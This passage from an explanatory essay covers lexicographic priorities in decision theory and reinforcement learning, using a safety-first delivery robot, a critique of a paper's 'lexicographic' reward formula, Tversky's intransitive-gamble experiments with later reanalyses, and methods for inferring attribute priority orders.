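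An ordinary delivery leaves the first number unchanged because it doesn't alter the risk of a later injury. The second number includes the reward for the delivery multiplied by 1 + *u₁*(*τ*), the probability that no injury follows. Suppose the robot earns 4 units for a delivery and then sets out on a trip that has a 10% chance of an injury and otherwise earns 10. Without discounting, the trip has a utility of (−0.1, 9), and the whole sequence has a utility of (−0.1, 0.9 × 4 + 9), or (−0.1, 12.6). The 4 units count only in the 90% of cases where nobody gets hurt, because all sequences that contain an injury are equally bad.

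This can lead to different choices from the definition that Skalse and colleagues use, in which every objective has its own total. Suppose the robot has two plans, each with a 10% risk of an injury that would end its run. In the first, it earns 5 units and then takes the risk. In the second, it takes the risk and then earns 5.2 units if it isn't injured. Both methods put safety above reward, but the plans are equally risky, so reward decides between them. With separate totals, reward earned before an injury still counts, so the first plan is worth 5 and the second 0.9 × 5.2, or 4.68, and the robot chooses the first. With the recursion, that reward doesn't count if the robot is injured, so the first plan is worth only 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, and the robot chooses the second.

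In the recursion, an injury is a terminal event, so a robot that has hurt one patient becomes indifferent to everything afterwards, including whether it hurts another. A designer who regards two injuries as worse than one needs a different model, such as one whose first number is minus the expected number of injuries.

### How a limit on risk differs

Designers more commonly handle safety with a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximizes its reward while keeping a measure of risk at or below a fixed limit. Suppose the designer allows a risk of at most 0.0005 per trip. The corridor exceeds the limit and the tunnel earns little, so the best policy is to choose between them with a fair coin toss, which gives an average risk of exactly 0.0005 and an average reward of 5.5.

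The robot's preference for the coin toss violates independence. The robot ranks the tunnel above the corridor, since only the tunnel meets the limit. Independence then requires the robot to rank the tunnel above a mixture of the two, but it prefers the mixture.

Under a limit, the best policy in one place may also depend on how often the robot starts somewhere else. If it always starts in the east wing, where it faces this choice, it can use the corridor half the time. If it starts half its trips in a west wing with only a safe route, it can take the corridor every time it starts in the east, because the limit applies to the average over all trips.

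Ordinary Markov decision processes don't have either problem, because there is always a policy that never randomizes and is best from every starting state. Shakerinava and colleagues prove the same for lexicographic ones. They keep only the actions that are best for the top objective in each state, then solve the remaining problem for the second objective, and so on. They conclude that these properties don't depend on continuity.

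Their proof assumes that every objective has a discount multiplier below 1. But the multiplier on safety in the recursion above is exactly 1, since an injury next year counts as much as one today, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover the safety-first robot. If the task ends within a fixed number of steps, one can get a similar result by working backwards from the last step and choosing the lexicographically best action each time.

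### How large a penalty would have to be

Now suppose the designer uses a single reward and deducts a penalty *P* whenever the robot injures someone. The corridor is worth 10 − 0.001*P* on average and the tunnel is worth 1. The robot takes the tunnel only if 0.001*P* is greater than 9, so the penalty must be above 9,000. If the risk in the corridor were one in a million, the penalty would have to be above 9 million. In general, the penalty must exceed the reward the robot gives up divided by the risk it avoids.

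A designer can do this calculation if she knows every route and every risk. If she doesn't know how small the differences in risk can be, no penalty is certain to be large enough, as with the courier firm's weights. Skalse and Abate (2024) make the related point in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a designer who approximates lexicographic priorities with weights needs some idea beforehand of the highest totals the agent could achieve.

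A penalty that leads the robot to the right choice can still leave it ranking the other options wrongly. With a penalty of 9,500, the robot correctly takes the tunnel. But the corridor is worth 0.5 and the dock 0, so the robot ranks a route that might injure someone above staying at the dock. If the tunnel closes, it will use the corridor. The penalty has to be above 10,000 for the robot to rank all three options correctly.

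Even that isn't enough once we include policies that randomize. Suppose the robot takes the corridor on one trip in a thousand and the tunnel on the rest. Its risk of injury is one in a million per trip, and its average reward is 1.009. Strict priority for safety ranks this policy below waiting at the dock, but a single reward ranks it lower only if the penalty is above 1,009,000. If the robot uses the corridor once in a million trips, the penalty has to be above a billion. For every penalty, some policy risks an injury and still ranks above waiting at the dock.

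### What a single reward can express

Skalse and Abate prove that no other Markovian reward, meaning one that depends only on the current state and action, would help. They define a reward as expressing a task if it ranks all policies correctly, rather than only putting the best one first. They show that a single Markovian reward can reproduce a ranking based on several objectives only if a weighted sum of those objectives also does.

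The proof starts from the fact that a policy's expected total is a sum over all states and actions, where the reward for each action in each state is multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the agent takes that action there. All the totals are therefore linear functions of the same visit counts. If a single reward ranks policies purely by their totals on the original objectives, its own total must be a weighted sum of those totals. Skalse and Abate compare this to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about combining the preferences of several people.

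A single reward therefore can't express lexicographic priorities, except in degenerate cases where no two of the objectives really differ. In those cases, each objective ranks all policies equally, or ranks them in the same order as another objective or in exactly the reverse order. If the robot could only choose between the corridor and the tunnel, earning more would always mean taking more risk, so safety and reward would be exact opposites. Any penalty above 9,000 would then rank every mixture of the two routes correctly. With the dock as a third option, safety and reward are no longer exact opposites.

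A single reward can still make a robot behave exactly as a lexicographic agent would, if the designer only wants the robot to follow the best policy. Skalse and Abate show that for any policy that never randomizes and depends only on the current state, there is a reward that makes it the only best policy. One such reward gives 0 for the action the policy would take in each state and −1 for any other.

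But the designer has to know the right behaviour before she can write this reward, and the reward would be useless in another building. Skalse and Abate use the stricter definition because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment. The result then depends on how the reward ranks the imperfect policies that the algorithm compares.

An observer who sees the robot take the tunnel every day learns only that any penalty is above 9,000, much as the courier firm's choices set only a lower limit on the weight it gives to safety. If the tunnel closed and the robot waited at its dock, the lower limit on the penalty would rise to 10,000.

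### The dispute over whether reward is enough

These results bear on a long-running argument in reinforcement learning. According to the "reward hypothesis", which Shakerinava and colleagues trace to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, we can think of goals as maximizing the expected sum of a single signal. In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton defended the use of a single reward in *Reward is enough*. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 with *Scalar reward is not enough*. According to Shakerinava and colleagues, *Scalar reward is not enough* argues that single rewards can encourage unsafe behaviour where safety is critical. Skalse and Abate describe it as a qualitative case, partly based on biology, that several rewards make a better foundation for general intelligence.

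Supporters of a single reward can point out that it is enough to produce any deterministic policy, including the safest one, and that strict priorities may be rare. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where the designer refuses every trade-off, and that a simpler single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

Critics can reply that reinforcement learning is mostly useful when the designer doesn't know the environment. The robot's penalty depended on the exact risk in the corridor, and a designer who had measured every such risk could have programmed the route directly. Skalse and Abate add that most methods for learning rewards from people fit a single Markovian reward, which assumes something false if the person has lexicographic priorities.

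For known buildings with known risks, a single reward seems good enough, and it is preferable because it is simpler. The critics have the better argument when a designer wants to write down her priorities once and have them hold in places she has never seen. We can't infer from either point whether real people or institutions have strict priorities.

### A "lexicographic" reward that isn't

This is easy to get wrong when turning priorities into a number. *EvoIdeator* (2026), a paper from Huawei and Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, describes a language model trained to propose research ideas. A second model judges each idea against nine yes-or-no goals. Five are primary: grounding in earlier work, feasibility, a clear problem, attention to risks, and a sound method. The other four are secondary: layout, writing, innovation, and length. The paper calls its reward lexicographic and describes a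 strict hierarchy in which the primary goals come first.

In the published formula, an idea's reward is the number of primary goals it meets, if it meets at least four. Otherwise, its reward is the number of goals it meets out of all nine. The table compares this formula with a simple alternative that gives five points for each primary goal and one for each secondary goal.

| Primary goals met (of 5) | Secondary goals met (of 4) | Published formula | 5 × primary + secondary |
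|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 29 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Under the published formula, an idea that meets three primary goals and all four secondary goals scores 7, while an idea that meets all nine goals scores only 5. If a model improves the first idea so that it meets a fourth primary goal, the reward falls from 7 to 4. An idea that fails four of the five primary goals can tie with one that meets them all. The formula also ignores secondary goals among the best ideas, where a lexicographic rule would use them to break ties. The alternative formula puts the number of primary goals strictly first, because four secondary goals together are worth less than one primary goal.

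The mistake probably affected much of the training. An idea can meet four primary goals only if it meets at least one of "problem" and "risk". In the paper's tests, 6% of the trained model's first drafts met "problem" and 3% met "risk", so at most 9% could have qualified for the case that favors primary goals. The rest earned one point for each goal they met, with length counting as much as feasibility. Training used a different judge from the tests, so the share may have differed there.

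The trained model did better than the untrained one on most primary goals. The paper explains its weaker results on innovation and length as the expected effect of putting scientific rigor first, but the formula gives little reason to expect this. A reader who inferred the model's priorities from the word "lexicographic" would be wrong about what its training rewarded.

### When every option carries some risk

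The example so far has relied on the tunnel being perfectly safe. In reality the robot might hit a technician there. Waiting at its dock might also cause harm, because a patient needs the medicine. Suppose the tunnel has a risk of one in ten million and another route has a risk of one in eleven million. A robot with strict priority for safety takes the second route even if it needs all day to get there. If two options almost never have exactly the same risk, then reward, the robot's second objective, almost never affects its choice. The philosopher Michael Huemer has raised this objection to strict priorities, and so have Frank Jackson and Michael Smith.

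Formal models often avoid the problem by building in exact ties. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate their theory with a small map in which leaving certain states has a 0.1 probability of disaster. From one state, an agent following the best policy gives up a high reward to go the safer way. In another state, both directions are equally safe, so the agent goes where the reward is higher. It can choose by reward there only because several states on the map have the same 0.1 probability.

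Exact ties are also hard to detect when the agent has to learn the risks. In *Beyond the Lower Bound*, Xue, Wan and colleagues (2025) study a learner that repeatedly picks one of several options and observes a noisy score on each objective. Options tie on an objective only if their true averages are exactly equal. In the simpler of the paper's two algorithms, the learner discards options that are clearly worse on the first objective, then on the second, and so on. It must be given the number of options that tie for best at each stage in advance, because it could never otherwise establish that two options with similar results were exactly equal. Separating two options whose averages differ by Δ takes a number of trials that grows with 1/Δ², so a difference of 0.001 takes on the order of a million trials.

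Their second algorithm uses the scores on all objectives at once, and its guarantees depend on a number *λ*, an upper limit on how much any option can gain on a lower objective, compared with the best option, for each unit it loses on a higher one. If we rescale the robot's rewards so that 10 units count as 1, the corridor gains 0.9 over the tunnel for an extra risk of 0.001, so *λ* must be at least 900. This is the penalty calculation in another form, because with two objectives, a weighted sum that gives the first a weight above *λ* would pick out the same best option. Nobody has to choose a penalty, but the worst-case guarantee for the second objective weakens in proportion to 1 + *λ*, so it is weaker when differences in risk are small.

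### Allowing some slack

The usual reply to the objection is to set a threshold on safety, which reinforcement learning researchers often call slack. Skalse and colleagues build this into their learning algorithms. In one family, the agent estimates, separately for each objective, the total reward it can expect after taking each action. For the first objective, it keeps every action whose estimate is within a tolerance *τ* of the highest. It does the same with the remaining actions for each later objective, then picks at random from those left.

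The agent also sometimes tries random actions, so that it keeps learning about all of them. Skalse and colleagues prove that it converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under several conditions. One is that *τ* is greater than zero but smaller than the smallest true difference between two actions on any objective. They admit this is a strong requirement, because the designer generally can't know that difference beforehand.

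Slack of this size prevents errors in the estimates from deciding the choice, but the agent still acts on every real difference, however small, so the objection from risk remains. Answering it would require slack larger than some real differences, and then the proof would no longer apply.

Skalse and colleagues give a weaker guarantee for larger slack. For the first two objectives, the agent's eventual total falls short of a lexicographically optimal policy's by at most *τ*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the discount factor. If the slack is one millionth and *γ* is 0.99, the shortfall is at most one ten-thousandth. This is larger than the slack itself because the slack applies to each decision and the losses add up. The bound grows without limit as *γ* approaches 1, which is the value of the safety multiplier in Shakerinava and colleagues' recursion.

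Another family of algorithms adjusts the policy directly. The agent improves its reward while keeping its performance on safety within a small tolerance of the best level it has reached. At any moment it maximizes a weighted sum, but it increases the weight on safety whenever safety falls too low. The designer therefore doesn't have to work out a weight like 9,000 in advance.

Skalse and colleagues tested both kinds of algorithm in simulations, with mixed results. In one, the agent had to cross a grid with dangerous squares while random pushes moved it off course a tenth of the time. The safest algorithm was one of theirs, but it earned no reward. This fits the objection from risk, although an agent that had failed to learn the task would produce the same result. Two of their other algorithms were about as safe as the better conventional methods and earned more reward. In a simulated road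 junction, every algorithm crashed about as often as an agent acting at random. The lexicographic ones still learned to reach their destination more often, so being unable to improve on the first objective didn't stop them from pursuing the second.

Instead of slack, the designer can set a target beyond which extra safety doesn't matter. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, use a journey as an example. Slack means taking at most 20% longer than the fastest possible time, while a target means arriving within 30 minutes. A robot with a target of one injury per million trips treats all policies that meet it as equally safe. If no policy meets the target, the robot chooses the safest one. Because the robot compares every policy with the same fixed level, a target can't produce the preference cycles that slack sometimes does.

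Targets make learning harder. Q-learning, a standard method, calculates the value of an action from the value of the state it leads to. Tercan and Prabhu point out that this fails with targets, because the right action may depend on how much the agent has already achieved. They find that Q-learning with targets performs badly in many cases, and sometimes the agent doesn't even reach its goal. They suggest solving a series of constrained problems instead, adding one target at a time in order of importance until the agent can no longer meet them all. With *K* objectives, this takes at most about *K* problems.

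Slack and targets both give up part of the Safety First axiom. A robot that ignores risks below one in a million will accept a risk of one in ten million for 9 more units of reward. Reward can then offset a risk of injury, at least when the risk is small enough.

The robot still doesn't behave as if it had a fixed penalty. If it accepts a risk of one in ten million for 9 units, the penalty would have to be below 90 million. If it also refuses a million units for a risk of 0.001, the penalty would have to be above a billion, so no single penalty fits both choices. An observer who can vary both the reward and the risk can therefore distinguish a fixed penalty from a safety target. An agent with a fixed penalty accepts larger risks for larger rewards, while an agent with a safety target keeps the same risk limit whatever the reward.

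## Gambles with nearly equal odds: Tversky's experiment

An agent with slack on its first objective, like a robot that ignores tiny differences in risk, can prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) designed five gambles to test whether people's preferences ever form such a cycle. Each gamble pays a prize with some probability and otherwise nothing.

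| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The chance of winning rises by 1/24 and the prize falls by 25 cents from each gamble to the next. Tversky printed the prize on each card as a number but showed the chance only as the black part of a disc, so nobody could calculate the average winnings. He expected some people to overlook a difference of 1/24 but to notice the difference between A and E.

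### How a threshold produces a cycle

Suppose someone follows a lexicographic semiorder, a rule that treats any difference below a threshold as a tie. She compares the chance of winning first, with a threshold of 3/24. Neighbouring gambles differ by only 1/24, so she treats them as tied and chooses by the prize. She prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. But A and E differ by 4/24, so she chooses between them by the chance of winning and prefers E to A.

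Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020) explain in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* that the threshold determines how many neighbouring gambles it takes to form a cycle. If a difference of 2/24 is enough to count, three are sufficient, because she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. With a threshold of 3/24 it takes four, and with 4/24 it takes all five.

No utility function can represent such preferences. It would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and so on down to E, and also give E a higher number than A. A cycle is therefore much stronger evidence against a utility function than the choices of the courier firm or the rice-first consumer, which always fit some large enough weight. A cycle also rules out a strict lexicographic ordering, which is transitive.

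### What the students chose

In a first session, Tversky showed 18 Harvard undergraduates the four neighbouring pairs and the pair A and E three times each. He kept the eight who usually chose the gamble with the higher prize in at least three of the neighbouring pairs but usually chose E over A. These students came back once a week for five weeks and chose from each of the ten pairs four times per session, for a total of 20 choices per pair. Tversky mixed in other gambles so that they wouldn't remember their earlier answers, and they played one of their chosen gambles for money.

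People don't always make the same choice twice, so Tversky said that a student preferred one gamble to another if he chose it more than half the time. By this definition, six of the eight students had cycles, all in the direction he had predicted. The first student's choices were typical:

| Difference in chance of winning | How often he took the gamble with the higher prize |
|---|---|
| 1/24 | A over B 75%, B over C 85%, C over D 80%, D over E 85% |
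| 2/24 | A over C 70%, B over D 65%, C over E 60% |
| 3/24 | A over D 45%, B over E 40% |
| 4/24 | A over E 15% |

A threshold of 3/24 predicts his majority choice in all ten pairs. Another student described much the same rule in an interview afterwards. When Tversky asked whether it might lead to intransitive preferences, he answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

In a second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose between imaginary college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky selected 15 students who seemed to follow a semiorder, estimated how large a difference in ability each of them ignored, and used those estimates to make up new applicants. About 31% of the students' choices among three applicants formed cycles. He would have expected 20% from people who had transitive preferences but chose inconsistently, and 30% from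 people using a semiorder.

This second result is less convincing evidence of how people choose without guidance. The instructions said that intellectual ability would naturally be the most important factor and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, which comes close to recommending the rule.

### Cycles from ordinary trade-offs

A cycle rules out a single utility for each gamble, but as Tversky himself pointed out, it doesn't show that the person refuses to trade one attribute against another. In his additive difference model, a person compares two options attribute by attribute, decides how much each advantage is worth, and adds up the results. A large difference can be worth more than several small ones put together, which can produce a cycle.

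For example, suppose someone compares two gambles by giving them points. The gamble with the higher prize gets one point for each 25 cents of difference, and the gamble with the better chance of winning gets 0.4 points times the square of the difference in twenty-fourths. When the gambles are one, two, three or four steps apart, the higher prize is worth 1, 2, 3 or 4 points, and the better chance is worth 0.4, 1.6, 3.6 or 6.4. She considers both attributes every time, but she still chooses the higher prize when the gambles are one or two steps apart and the better chance when they are further apart, as the first student did.

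The two rules lead to different choices if we raise the prize for A to $6. A's advantage over E in prize money is now worth 8 points, so this person switches to A. Someone with a threshold of 3/24 still takes E, and would do so however large A's prize was.

Tversky proved that the additive difference model rules out cycles of preference only in special cases. With three or more attributes, the value of every difference must be proportional to its size. With two, the same function must turn differences into values for both attributes, apart from a change of units.

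Two details of Tversky's results fit trade-offs better than a fixed threshold. First, one student's preference for the higher prize weakened gradually as the difference in odds grew, whereas a fixed threshold with a constant rate of error would produce one sudden switch. A threshold that varied from day to day could also explain this, though. Second, in a session where 36 new students each saw three sets of gambles, 13 met the criterion Tversky had used to select the first group when they saw the original set. When he doubled the differences in odds, only six did, as one would expect if larger differences are harder to ignore. But the number also fell, to eight, when he kept the original odds and reduced the differences between prizes to 10 cents. A person who treats neighbouring gambles as tied on odds should still take the higher prize, even if it is only 10 cents more. These numbers are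 too small to settle the matter.

### Could the students have changed their minds?

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), object that a person can have transitive preferences every time she chooses and still appear to have a cycle when we add up her choices. They imagine a professor who meets a student three times a week at whichever of two places is closer to her classroom. Her classroom changes from day to day, so her ranking does too:

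- On Mondays the alumni center is closest, then the library, then the coffee shop.
- On Wednesdays it is the library, then the coffee shop, then the alumni center.
- On Fridays it is the coffee shop, then the alumni center, then the library.

Over the term, she picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. This is a cycle by Tversky's definition, even though she always chooses the shorter walk.

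Changing preferences can't explain everything, however. If someone takes *x* over *y* 90% of the time and *y* over *z* 90% of the time, she must hold both preferences at least 80% of the time. If her preferences are always transitive, she must therefore take *x* over *z* at least 80% of the time. In general, when *P*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that she takes *x* over *y*,

*P*(*x*, *y*) + *P*(*y*, *z*) − *P*(*x*, *z*) ≤ 1.

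Psychologists call this the triangle inequality. For five gambles there are 20 such inequalities, and any choice probabilities that satisfy all of them fit some mixture of transitive rankings.

Tversky's first student took A over C 70% of the time and C over E 60% of the time, so he should have taken A over E at least 30% of the time, or six times out of 20, but he did so only three times. He also violated five other conditions, but all by small amounts. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested the 20 conditions together, they found that a person whose preferences were always transitive could easily have produced his choices by chance (*p* = 0.34).

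Of the eight students, two met every condition and only one had statistically significant violations, though another was borderline. Tversky had picked these eight from 18 volunteers because they seemed likely to have cycles, so a single significant result could be a false positive. His original statistical test was also faulty. He reported significant cycles for five students, but only one remained significant when Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected the test in 1985.

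Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, adjusting the prizes for inflation. They added a set of gambles with equal average winnings and another with prizes such as sandwiches and movie rentals. Each student again made 20 choices per pair. One person violated the conditions significantly in both sets with cash prizes, and nobody did in the set with non-cash prizes. Two significant results in 54 tests is about what a 5% false-alarm rate would produce.

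These results show that changing but transitive preferences can explain most of the data, but they don't establish that this explanation is right. Suppose someone always has the same cycle of preferences but makes mistakes. If she errs on 20% of choices, the left side of the inequality is 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2, or 1.4, and enough data will reveal the cycle. If she errs on a third of them, the sum is exactly 1 and she meets the condition, so the test can't detect a real cycle in anyone this inconsistent. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that some mixture of intransitive preferences might fit the same data. They estimate that their test would detect a violation about 77% of the time, but this is an average over choice probabilities drawn at random, many of which presumably depart from transitivity much more than those of Tversky's students.

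### How many people have cycles?

In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) used far more people and fewer repetitions. In their first experiment, 417 students chose between Tversky's gambles on a computer, with the chances of winning written as numbers. Another 327 saw prizes 100 times as large. Each person saw every pair twice.

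The repetition let Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimate how often people make mistakes. Suppose a person has a fixed preference between two gambles and errs with probability *e* each time. The probability that she errs exactly once, and so gives different answers on the two occasions, is 2*e*(1 − *e*). If 32% of people change their answer, *e* is 0.2. We can then estimate how many people really have cyclic preferences, because they should tend to repeat the cycle, while a cycle caused by a mistake will usually disappear the second time.

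Very few people repeated a cycle. For gambles A, C and E, five of the 417 students repeated the cycle that a semiorder predicts, and five repeated the opposite cycle, while 220 ranked the gambles by the chance of winning and did so both times. Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimate that about 5% of this group had real cycles, as did about 1% of the group with larger prizes.

These three gambles wouldn't reveal a threshold of 2/24, since someone who notices differences of that size ranks all three by their odds. But the other pairs give little sign that people have this threshold. Only 18 of the 417 people took the higher prize in all four neighbouring pairs, as such a threshold would predict, and only five of those preferred E to A.

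The difference from Tversky's results seems partly due to how he displayed the odds. Birnbaum and Gutierrez ran a second experiment with 321 students and a follow-up with 340 people recruited online. Everyone saw pie charts, and about half also saw the percentages. The estimated share with real cycles was about 6% among those who saw only the charts, and between 1% and 2% among the rest. Some people may have cycled because they couldn't see the difference between two similar charts, rather than because they followed a rule for setting priorities. These people could still trade off prizes against odds in the usual way whenever they noticed a difference.

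To test this, Birnbaum and Gutierrez gave the 321 students two further choices:

| | Gamble R | Gamble S |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 5% chance of $7.25, otherwise $1.25 | 5% chance of $4.25, otherwise $3.25 |
| Second choice | 95% chance of $7.25, otherwise $1.25 | 95% chance of $4.25, otherwise $3.25 |

Within each choice, R and S offer the same chance of the larger prize. Someone who compares the gambles one attribute at a time finds a tie on probability and has to decide by the prizes, which are the same in both choices. She should pick R in both choices or S in both, whatever her thresholds and order of priorities. But 190 of the 321 people picked S in the first choice and R in the second both times they saw the pair of choices. So did 26 of the 37 people who met Tversky's criterion for a likely cycle. This is good evidence that most people, including most of those who seem to have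 cycles, combine prizes with probabilities.

Birnbaum (2010) reached a similar conclusion from three new tests, in which few people made choices that fit any lexicographic semiorder.

### Later reanalyses

Smaller laboratory studies have found more cycles. According to Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 33% of people in a 1977 study and 36% in a 1987 study met Tversky's criterion, compared with fewer than 10% in their own first experiment. But the criterion is lenient and doesn't correct for mistakes.

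In *Violations of transitive preference* (2024), Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues reanalyzed Tversky's data and four replications, including the one by Regenwetter and colleagues. They compared a threshold model, which includes a version of the lexicographic semiorder with random variation, with a simple form of the additive difference model. For two thirds of the participants for whom they could make a prediction, the best fit was a version of one of these models that predicts cycles. For about a fifth of all participants, trade-offs that allow violations of transitivity explained the choices significantly better than a threshold did.

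Ranyard and colleagues also report that a Bayesian analysis from 2014 found strong evidence of cycles, in Tversky's sense, for six of his eight students. For three of them, it also found strong evidence against any mixture of transitive rankings. The standard test checks whether transitive preferences could plausibly have produced the data, while the Bayesian analysis measures how much better or worse they predict the data than a model without that restriction. Choices can be fairly unsurprising under transitivity and still be much more likely under another model.

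The laboratory studies collected many choices from each person, which makes it easier to detect a cycle in that person's choices. But some of these studies selected people who seemed likely to have a cycle, so the share of participants with cycles doesn't show how common they are in general. The experiments by Birnbaum and Gutierrez are better evidence on that, and suggest that cycles on these gambles are rare but real. Even a real cycle doesn't show that someone has lexicographic priorities, because the additive difference model explains some cycles better.

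### Which choices would refute the rule?

A lexicographic semiorder is hard to refute if we don't know which criteria the person uses. Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, prove that the rule can produce every possible pattern of choices between pairs, as long as we can list the options, which we can do for any finite set.

This is because, for any pattern of choices between the five gambles, we can give each gamble its own criterion, which scores that gamble 1, the gambles chosen over it 0, and the gambles it beats −1. Only a difference of 2 counts. If the person picks D over B, D's criterion gives D a score of 1 and B a score of −1, so it favors D. B's criterion gives B a score of 1 and D a score of 0, and the other three give each of them 0 or −1, so D and B tie on all four. The same reasoning works for every pair, whatever the order of the criteria.

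These criteria don't correspond to anything a person would naturally care about. Choices between pairs can't rule them out, but choices from larger sets can. Manzini and Mariotti extend the rule to larger sets by elimination. At each stage, the person discards every option that some remaining option beats by more than the threshold on the current criterion, continuing until one option is left.

Suppose someone picks C over A and C over E, but picks A when she can have any of the three. No lexicographic semiorder allows this:

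1. Consider the first criterion that eliminates anything from the set of three. It can't eliminate C. If A or E beat C on this criterion, that gamble would also have beaten C when there were only two options, since no earlier criterion separates any of them.
2. It can't eliminate A, because she ends up choosing A.
3. It must therefore eliminate E and leave A and C. But then the remaining criteria select C, as they did when she chose between those two alone.

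Manzini and Mariotti generalize this argument into a condition they call reducibility. In any collection of the sets from which a person chooses, one of the sets must contain two options, *x* and *y*, such that removing *y* from any set in the collection that also contains *x* never changes her choice, as long as the smaller set is in the collection too. If there are finitely many options and we know her choice from every possible set, she satisfies this condition exactly when some lexicographic semiorder fits all her choices.

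The condition allows cycles. If she prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, she may choose any of the three from the full set, depending on the order of her criteria. Such data also don't determine the size of her thresholds, because whenever some lexicographic semiorder fits, another that grades options only as good, neutral or bad fits equally well.

The rule is much easier to refute if we fix the criteria in advance. There are 1,024 possible patterns of choice between Tversky's five gambles, and a lexicographic rule with freely chosen criteria can produce all of them. If the chance of winning and the prize are the only criteria and neither has a threshold, the rule can produce just two, one for each order of priority. If we allow one fixed threshold on whichever criterion comes first, and let the other settle any tie, it can produce eight, six of which contain cycles.

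A threshold makes the rule more realistic, but a researcher who can adjust it after seeing the choices can more easily make the rule fit. In 2006 the psychologists Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed a version called the priority heuristic, which fixes the threshold on probability at 0.1. For Tversky's gambles, it predicts that most people will go by the prize when the gambles are one or two steps apart and by the odds otherwise. In every group that Birnbaum and Gutierrez tested, it mispredicted the majority's choice in seven of the ten pairs. With a threshold below 1/24, however, a lexicographic semiorder predicts the majority's choice in all ten.

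## Ranking computers and phones: finding the order of known attributes

A marketing researcher who asks people to compare phones chooses which attributes to show them. If she shows only battery life, price and camera, she can ignore the made-up criteria that let a lexicographic semiorder fit any pattern of choices between pairs. If she also assumes that each person ranks these attributes in strict priority, she only has to find the order. A computer can do this almost instantly for a handful of attributes, but it is much harder to tell whether the assumption is true.

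### The pattern Fishburn's axioms require

Fishburn's 1975 axioms describe how strict priority shows up in someone's choices. Goswami and colleagues call the central axiom the noncompensation condition. It says that a choice depends only on which attributes favor which option, not on the size of the differences, as with the courier firm's routes.

A researcher can test this condition without knowing the order of priority. Suppose a shopper chooses a phone whose battery lasts an hour longer over an otherwise identical one that costs €10 less. If she switches when the other phone costs €300 less, she violates the condition, because the first phone still has the longer battery life and the other still has the lower price.

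Someone can meet the condition without having strict priorities, for example by picking whichever phone is better on more attributes. Suppose she scores three phones as follows, where higher numbers are better.

| Phone | Battery | Camera | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Z | 1 | 3 | 2 |

She prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two attributes to one. If we also require transitivity, this cycle is impossible and one attribute must outweigh the other two. To see why, assume she is not indifferent between X and Y. If she prefers Y to X, price alone outweighs battery and camera. If she prefers X to Y, her ranking of Y and Z determines which attribute dominates. If she prefers Z to Y, camera alone outweighs the other two. If she ranks Y at least as high as Z, transitivity requires her to prefer X to Z, so battery alone outweighs the other two.

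According to Goswami and colleagues, Fishburn's proof also finds a smallest decisive set of attributes and shows that this set has only one member. The proof is closely related to Kenneth Arrow's theorem that any voting method meeting a few reasonable conditions makes one voter a dictator. Fishburn's attributes take the place of Arrow's voters, and he called their strict order a "hierarchy of dictators".

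The argument about X, Y and Z needs three levels of each attribute. With yes-or-no attributes, the noncompensation condition can't distinguish strict priority from a weighted sum, because every advantage on a given attribute is the same size. If a shopper gives three such attributes weights of 5, 4 and 3, her choices always meet the condition, even though she would give up the first attribute for the other two together. Many marketing studies use attributes with just two levels. Goswami and colleagues mention a related criticism by Petri and Voorneveld, who point out that Arrow's method of proof needs at least three levels per attribute, while one of Fishburn's axioms makes only two matter.

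### Finding the order by elimination

Suppose a shopper has made six choices between pairs of phones. The table compares each phone she chose with the one she rejected, and a "better" price means a lower one.

| Choice | Battery | Price | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | better | worse | worse |
| 2 | better | worse | better |
| 3 | tie | better | worse |
| 4 | tie | tie | better |
| 5 | better | better | worse |
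| 6 | tie | better | tie |

1. Look for an attribute that never contradicts her choices. Price contradicts choices 1 and 2, and camera contradicts 1, 3 and 5, but she never chose the phone with the worse battery. Put battery first.
2. Delete choices 1, 2 and 5, which battery settles. In the other three, price never contradicts her and camera does so once. Put price second.
3. Delete choices 3 and 6. Camera gets choice 4 right, so it comes third.

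Kohli and Jedidi (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, and Yee, Dahan and colleagues (2007), in *Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference*, independently developed versions of this algorithm. If some order fits all the choices, the algorithm will find one that does. Putting an uncontradicted attribute first is never a mistake, because moving it to the front of any order that fits gives another order that fits. The attribute correctly predicts every choice it settles. In all the other choices the phones tie on it, so the rest of the order decides them as before.

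But more than one order may fit the same choices. Without choices 1 and 2, none of the shopper's choices would go against price either, so she could have put either battery or price first. Only choices in which the two attributes favor different phones can show which one she puts first.

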